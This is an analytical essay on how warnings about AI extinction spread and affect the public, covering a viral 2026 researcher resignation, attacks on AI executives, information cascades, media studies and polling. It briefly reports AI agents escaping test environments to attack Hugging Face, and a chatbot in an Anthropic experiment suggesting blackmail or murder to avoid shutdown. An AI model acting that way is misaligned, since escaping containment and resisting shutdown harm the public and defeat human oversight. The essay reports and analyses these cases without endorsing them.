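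Peaceful politics may also give angry people an outlet. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that organising gives them "something other than violence to do", and Lubrano says the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Moreno-Gama had barely tried peaceful politics, since his involvement with PauseAI never went beyond its chat server. Kirchner had organised protests for well over a year, but his colleagues say he renounced nonviolence.

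### Why a few cases can't settle it

If a million people took the warnings seriously and one of them committed an attack in a given year, that count would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run average anywhere from one attack in 40 years to more than five a year. The actual size of the audience is unknown, and the number of cases depends on whether Kirchner and the Zizians are counted.

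Even a good estimate of the rate of violence wouldn't show what caused it, because nobody knows how many of the same people would have become violent without the warnings. If warnings raised the number of attacks from one a decade to one a year, almost everyone who heard them would still be peaceful, so defenders can't refute Weiss-Blatt by pointing to the peaceful listeners. An attacker's old posts don't prove the critics' case either, because journalists search those posts after an attack, but hardly anyone looks for equally frightened young men who did nothing.

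A more informative study would sort threats against AI companies by motive and check whether those about extinction rose after a widely publicized event, such as Coxon's resignation in September 2026. It would also need to track threats against executives in other industries, in case threats were rising generally.

### The people who approved

People familiar with AI quickly condemned the firebombing, but many outsiders seemed delighted, according to Transformer. Some Instagram users asked where they could donate to a bail fund. People expressed similar admiration for Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. The tech journalist Brian Merchant argued that the appeal of such stories goes beyond AI safety, because they single out billionaires who answer to almost nobody.

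Approval of the attack seems to have come mostly from people outside the circles that talk about extinction all the time, which suggests that fear of extinction wasn't the main reason for it. Those who approved were probably angrier about wealth, power or jobs, and that anger could lead to attacks on AI executives even if nobody had ever warned of extinction. Moreno-Gama may have felt both kinds of hostility. He wrote about extinction, but an earlier Wall Street Journal story, which Ellis and colleagues link to, reported that he had also called for "Luigi-ing" tech executives.

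The online comments are weak evidence about his motive, because a journalist chose them and joking about an attack is very different from committing one. People in AI safety also had an interest in condemning him, since the attack threatened their reputation. Stop AI gave better evidence of sincerity in November 2025, when it reported its co-founder to the police before anyone outside the group was known to have been hurt, even though this was bound to bring bad publicity.

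## How warnings spread through news and social media

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares him with two researchers who had left AI companies with warnings before him. Jan Leike, a more senior researcher who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, complained in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril" and drew about 1 million views in two days.

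X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and many people scroll past without reading. View counts are therefore better for comparing posts than for counting readers, though Lichtenberg at one point treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's.

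### From resignation to Congress

The summer had already been alarming. AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI staff published several worried blog posts just before Coxon resigned.

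Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some who sounded measured in the press were privately frightened. At Anthropic, he thought, people understood the danger but carried on because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly. Near the end he was more hopeful, because he thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. He also thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

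He gave up some money to say this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

Shortly after the posts appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply drew another 41 million views. Hubinger called the probability a personal estimate and didn't show how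 he had reached it, so outsiders learn what a specialist with unusually good access believes but can't check his reasoning.

It wasn't a new opinion, either. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, quotes a talk from 2022 in which Hubinger guessed that an AI that thought it could kill people would do so. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

Other researchers supported Coxon's warning. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split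 Silicon Valley*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump said he wasn't worried about extinction and was more concerned about losing the AI race, according to *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

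Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Their leaders were calmer than the headline suggests. The House had four working days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned. The episode clearly changed what politicians were talking about that week, but it is much harder to credit it with any particular law.

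The message also changed a little as journalists retold it. Coxon had described what people who build AI believe. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as Coxon's own claim. Coxon probably does believe it, but showing that his colleagues are afraid takes different evidence from showing that their fear is justified. Forlini also complains that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do, although his sixth post mentioned pacing agreements and a temporary ban. The published view counts seem to be for the first post, so a large share of its viewers may never have reached the sixth.

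### Why this post and not the others

Support from colleagues is one obvious difference, since someone who runs the work and still has the job is harder to dismiss than a single unhappy employee. Yet the July letter caused much less of a stir, even though its more than 1,100 signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Perhaps people pass on one man's statement that everyone might die more readily than a letter about pacing. Hubinger's reply also came after the first burst of attention, so it can't explain that burst. Hour-by-hour view counts would show how much attention the reply added.

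Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive to warnings than they had been to earlier ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that systems from Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of their test environments. Hubinger's history supports this explanation, since he had given much the same warning for years with little notice outside the field. But the July letter was a direct response to an AI escape and didn't spread like this, so a frightening incident isn't enough to cause such a reaction, though it may be necessary.

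Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. Polls shifted from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. According to Platformer, a Gallup survey in May found that 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. By September, someone who resented the industry over electricity bills had a reason to share an accusation against it, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

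This is plausible, but many things rose in 2026, including AI's abilities and the number of incidents, and any of them would fit the same dates. The claim would be more convincing if people in towns fighting a data centre had shared Coxon's post more than people elsewhere.

Alarm about AI also had an audience before September. In February 2026, the month Sharma resigned, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening", which drew tens of millions of views. The date alone therefore can't explain the difference between their audiences. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet realised how much Covid would change their lives. He warned mainly about office jobs and gave readers specific advice, such as practising with the best AI tools and saving money. Sharma's message was vaguer and gave the public less to act on.

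Some critics attribute Coxon's reach to organisation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI doom before he joined either company, and that the network orchestrated the launch. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. Coxon did prepare, arranging an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, but has no proof and regards this as normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day, which made the launch look like a campaign. Preparation can help a post spread at first, but campaigners prepare many announcements, and Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew this one would travel so far.

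The last possibility is luck, which deserves more weight than it usually gets. Small advantages can have large effects when people pass something on. Suppose each person who sees a post leads 0.9 other people to see it, on average. The post then gets 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, views for every person in the original audience. If the average rises to 0.9964, it gets about 278 views, or 28 times as many, although each viewer brings in only 11% more people. Real sharing is messier because a few famous accounts and the platform's ranking software matter so much, but a small difference could still produce the 28-fold gap between Coxon and Leike.

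An experiment published in 2006 shows how much luck can affect what becomes popular. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided some participants among eight separate copies of the music website, where they could see how often others in that copy had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other song could be a hit in one copy and a flop in another.

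Nobody can rerun September 2026 to see how much of the reaction depended on chance. The best guess is that the incidents and the anger at the industry made a reaction like this likely at some point in the year, and that luck had a lot to do with which resignation started it.

### When popularity looks like evidence

People may start to believe a warning because everyone is talking about it. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade, a process in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more repetition. The process depends on a mental shortcut: people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who has seen five headlines about extinction in a week thinks of it easily, finds it more plausible and mentions it to a friend, who then has an example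 too.

Concern for reputation can speed the spread of warnings, because people with doubts may keep quiet when everyone around them sounds alarmed. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them, but would say so only anonymously.

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and stop using their own evidence. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s. For example, suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is serious. Each has a private clue, perhaps from their own reading, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not the clues behind those choices. Anyone still undecided after weighing everything follows their own clue.

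The first person follows their own clue because they have nothing else to go on. The second person also follows their own clue, although if it disagrees with the first person's choice, the two cancel out and leave the second person undecided. If the first two choices match, the third person can infer that both clues pointed that way. It then makes sense for the third person to copy, even if their own clue points the other way, because it is outweighed two to one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have made the same choice with either clue, so the fourth person copies too, and so does everyone after that.

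The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two people start over. When a cascade forms, the chance that it is wrong is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

A cascade is wrong less often than one person deciding alone, who is wrong 30% of the time, but far more often than a secret vote. If 101 people with clues that are each right 70% of the time voted in secret, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. In a cascade, a million people who agree may have no more evidence between them than the first two had. Cascades are also wrong more often when the clues are weaker. If each clue is right only 55% of the time, which may be more realistic for a question as hard as AI extinction, about 40% of cascades are wrong.

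In both examples, most cascades reach the right answer. Lichtenberg points out that an availability cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Someone who learns that a million people agree because of a cascade should count their agreement as only a few opinions, but this discovery doesn't make the warning itself less likely to be true.

The model fits some of the people in this episode better than others. Hubinger had held his view for years and works on the problem, so he was not copying Coxon, though people at the same company may share the same evidence and mistakes. A member of Congress who knows little about AI and sees colleagues calling for action fits the model much better. Readers on X fall somewhere in between, because they could see Coxon's reasons as well as his conclusion but had few facts to check. The journalist Ian Krietzberg complained, according to Forlini,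 that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public, and another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, accused him of "vagueposting".

Their complaint matters because information cascades rest on so little evidence that one good new piece of public evidence can reverse them. Internal documents from Anthropic, for example, would have given readers something to judge besides one another's reactions. Hubinger's 10% is one person's estimate, so it adds no new evidence when more campaigners cite it.

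### Which words people click and share

Lambert thinks the post spread partly because "fear sells". The best evidence on headlines gives this only mixed support. It comes from the website Upworthy, which used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. In 2023 the psychologist Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these versions, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, which would turn 1,000 clicks into about 1,023. Because visitors saw the headlines at random, this is good evidence that the words themselves caused the increase. The effect was small, however, and words expressing fear slightly reduced clicks, although words expressing sadness increased them.

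Upworthy specialised in uplifting stories, and the tests ran from 2013 to 2015, so its visitors may have been less drawn to frightening headlines than people who follow AI news now. Still, the result counts against the claim that frightening headlines always get more clicks.

People may also share different things from what they click on, since others can see what they share. In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues analysed about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Words that were only emotional, such as "fear", had a less consistent effect.

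Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn re-tested the link between moral language and retweets in 2021 on other sets of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also found a similar link between retweets and how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared, which shows how easily this kind of analysis can mislead. Brady's group later ran a larger, preregistered test, pooled it with earlier data, and found the link again, though it was smaller on average than in the first study. The effect is probably real, but it varies a lot with the topic. None of these studies changed the wording of tweets at random, so it's possible that people use moral language most when they write about events that would have spread anyway.

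Attacking opponents may do more to spread a post. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) studied 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. For each word that referred to the other political side, the odds of sharing were 67% higher. This is also a correlation, and the study was about political parties rather than AI.

The three resignation posts fit this research fairly well. Coxon wrote that two named companies were "gambling with our lives", which is both a moral accusation and a frightening claim. Leike also blamed his employer, but for neglecting safety, which sounds less deadly. Sharma's line about a world in peril blamed nobody. The posts' audience sizes ranked in the order the research would predict, but with only three posts that differed in many other ways, that could easily be a coincidence. Strong wording isn't enough to reach a wide audience. Hubinger said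 in a 2022 talk that an AI "just murders us", and hardly anybody outside the field heard it.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Ordinary news coverage gives extinction far less space than the September episode might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk. The table shows how many of those articles mentioned each of six kinds of risk. An article could count toward more than one.

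| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category covered loss of control and AI-driven war as well as extinction, so the share about extinction itself was probably lower. The percentages also leave out articles that reported no harm. Existential articles make up less than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected.

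These figures are approximate. The AI model GPT-4o sorted the risks into categories, and about 15% of the 1,060 answers the researchers checked were plainly wrong. The researchers also couldn't download most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so some major newspapers may be under-represented. Above all, the data end in October 2024. A count for September 2026 would presumably show far more coverage of extinction, at least for a few weeks.

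Differences between regions were modest. Europe and the Middle East tied for the highest share of articles mentioning existential risk, at 9.0%. Africa had the lowest share, and societal risks dominated coverage there more than in any other region. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Politically neutral outlets reported less on nearly every kind of risk than left- or right-leaning outlets did.

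*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets could cover the same category of risk but describe quite different problems. Under AI safety and failures, left-leaning outlets tended to describe systems that don't work well enough, such as chatbots with flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning outlets tended to describe systems that are too powerful, including ones that might wipe out humanity. On misuse, right-leaning outlets worried about governments making AI "woke", and left-leaning ones worried about AI spreading far-right content.

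The researchers supported these contrasts with examples but didn't count how often each one occurred. The right-leaning group made up only about 6% of the 7,893 American articles. The two studies also drew on the same news database over the same period, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Still, the contrast could help explain why politicians as far apart as Cruz and Sanders both responded to Coxon. One audience had been reading about machines that escape control and the other about companies that release unreliable products, and his accusation fit what both had read.

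### The people who make the messages

Many of the warnings people now see come from professional video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators. Some had made videos about climate change or romance novels. During the programme, 60% of what they make must be about AI's effects on society, which can mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects since starting a programme for them in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

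ControlAI, the group that lobbies legislators, has also paid for videos. The 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total by the time of the article. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI was behind all of these videos, so most of the difference must come from the creators' existing audiences and their skill at making videos, which matter far more to a campaigner's reach than scarier wording.

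Sponsored creators don't necessarily share their sponsors' views on AI. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly talks about AI and work. Sponsors pay partly to reach viewers like hers, who might not otherwise hear from the AI safety world, but they may hear a very different message from the one at a PauseAI march.

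Opponents of regulation have more money for politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta has set up political funds of its own. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would need more than 80 years to spend $100 million on creators. The comparison is a little unfair, because election advertising costs much more than YouTube videos. Donors worried about AI have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into research and policy groups over the past decade. The industry is also divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

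The industry's side tells its own alarming story, in which "doomers" hold back American progress and push for rules that favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed doomers' rhetoric for the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. If Rathje's results apply here, naming an enemy should help these messages spread, as it may have helped Coxon's. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's present effects on civil rights.

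Creators learn from view counts which tone to use. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel about AI risk has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then found a more disturbing detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views.

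Spartz didn't invent the detail. The tone of warnings can become more extreme without anyone lying, because creators choose which findings to feature. A research paper may contain twenty findings, most of them undramatic. If creators try several as titles and keep whichever gets the most clicks, viewers will mainly hear about the most shocking one, and may take it as typical of what AI systems do. But one video is weak evidence that the word "murder" was responsible. YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason. To find out, Spartz would have had to show the two titles to viewers at random, as Upworthy did. He seems to have drawn his own conclusion anyway, and has moved from covering industry news towards stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world.

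## What extinction warnings do to the people who hear them

Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone might worry more, raise her estimate of how likely that is, start ranking AI above other political issues, or act on the warning, such as by writing to a politician. A warning can have any of these effects without the others. For example, a smoker who learns the odds of lung cancer may believe them and keep smoking.

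Researchers have rarely measured how extinction warnings affect the people who hear them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found almost nothing about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Only about one study in eight was a survey experiment, the kind best suited to showing a message's effects.

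### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called such warnings "fearmongering narratives", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. If the critics are right about individuals, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about problems such as biased software and job losses.

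Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

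In the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings would rise by about that much if one reader in four moved up a point.

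Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing present harms (by 0.18 points). In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably a fluke, though these results can't rule out a small effect.

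The participants read only a few headlines before answering questions, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who read about extinction for years. Participants rated present harms as more likely than extinction, but they rated the impact of both about the same. Some present harms are already happening, so even someone terrified of extinction should rate them as more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but the experiments don't show that people find present harms worse than extinction.

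Extinction warnings could also distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether concern about extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from other problems. One version of this argument is that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and so distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.

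Government action in 2023 gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, even though extinction had been in the news for months. But a few days later, the British government's AI summit devoted most of its discussions of risk to catastrophic dangers. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had argued that the warnings were a distraction, has since said he was wrong.

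### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might change people's minds more than headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after the event.

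About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. In each, they chose a range for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average from about 51% to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

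| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved further than experts because the arguments were new to them. Having more room to move doesn't explain it, since both groups started with similar estimates. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone impressed by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little. The fall in experts' estimates comes from two people.

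This audience's reaction is a poor guide to how a typical audience would respond. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 57% already put the risk at 40% or more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

The survey also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from other possible reasons for giving a higher number, such as wanting to please the speaker or picking up the mood of the room. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, those who remained would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and the missing answers. They treat the audience's growing confidence as further evidence that beliefs really changed, but social pressure could raise confidence too. Soares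 was both the speaker and an author of the survey.

The survey does show that estimates can rise after an event like this even when the audience starts out worried. To measure how much of the rise the arguments caused, organisers could offer places by lottery, also survey the people who missed out, and ask everyone again a month later. Field randomly gave some AI experts a warning to read and others a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. But 111 experts split among four texts were enough to detect only a large effect.

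Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% at Harvard. A person can agree that dozens of problems should be global priorities, so these figures don't show how people rank AI against other issues. Measuring that requires making people choose between them.

### How many people expect extinction

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who expect or fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

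In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked about the same danger in late 2024, and MarketingProfs reports the results. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. The best-known figure, 53%, comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) gives a much lower one.

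Two polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. Public First conducted one for Politico, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik breaks down the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| When | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
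| November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Yahoo/YouGov |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Sputnik |
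| Published 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The share of people expecting the worst probably didn't halve between October 2025 and June 2026, while AI was becoming more capable. The Argument surveyed registered voters, Yahoo/YouGov surveyed all adults, and the two polls worded their questions differently. "Destroy humanity" can suggest the ruin of civilisation or of what makes people human, whereas "go extinct" is less ambiguous.

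Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. They would count among the alarmed 63% in September but not the 53% in October 2025. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes a judgement about risk as fear. Only 17% in that poll thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain.

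Questions about concern are ambiguous in another way. A person may be concerned because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is very unlikely. Some people may also be thinking of humans using AI to do harm, rather than AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI.

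Poll results also depend on the answers offered, because people who want a slowdown have to pick something else when that isn't an option. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

YouGov's repeated question gives a better idea of how opinion changes. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, despite the warnings in between. By September 2026 it had risen again, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 and slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In another poll that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the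 risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

No poll seems to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after Coxon resigned, but Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question about AI. In March, 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), and in late September 53% did. The September warnings therefore did little to change how people see AI in everyday life, though they may have changed what people think about extinction.

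### Which warnings people choose

Campaigners mostly care about concern and belief because they hope these will lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for the messages most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

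Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The theme of weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how well any of them works. The lowest-ranked message may still persuade most people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written message could have done the same for extinction. The study also recorded only which messages participants picked on a screen, not signatures or letters.

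Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. Another works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. People who advise on messages have an interest in finding that the choice of message matters. But the authors also think the danger of extinction is real, and write that warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

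Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the evidence behind a warning may matter as much as its theme. Engagious, a communications firm, had focus groups of liberals and conservatives rate a script as they listened. The July script backed its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

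The improvement could have other causes. The firm changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it didn't assign people to the scripts at random. The result is still useful because the incident is both frightening and concrete.

### Believing it and carrying on

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The headline's claim that they "don't care" is too strong, because AI might be third on their list.

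The article doesn't compare how voters who expect extinction and other voters rank AI, but the figures allow a rough comparison. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely, and 25% think so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then about 2% think so and do rank it there. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to how voters ranked AI. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two didn't think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

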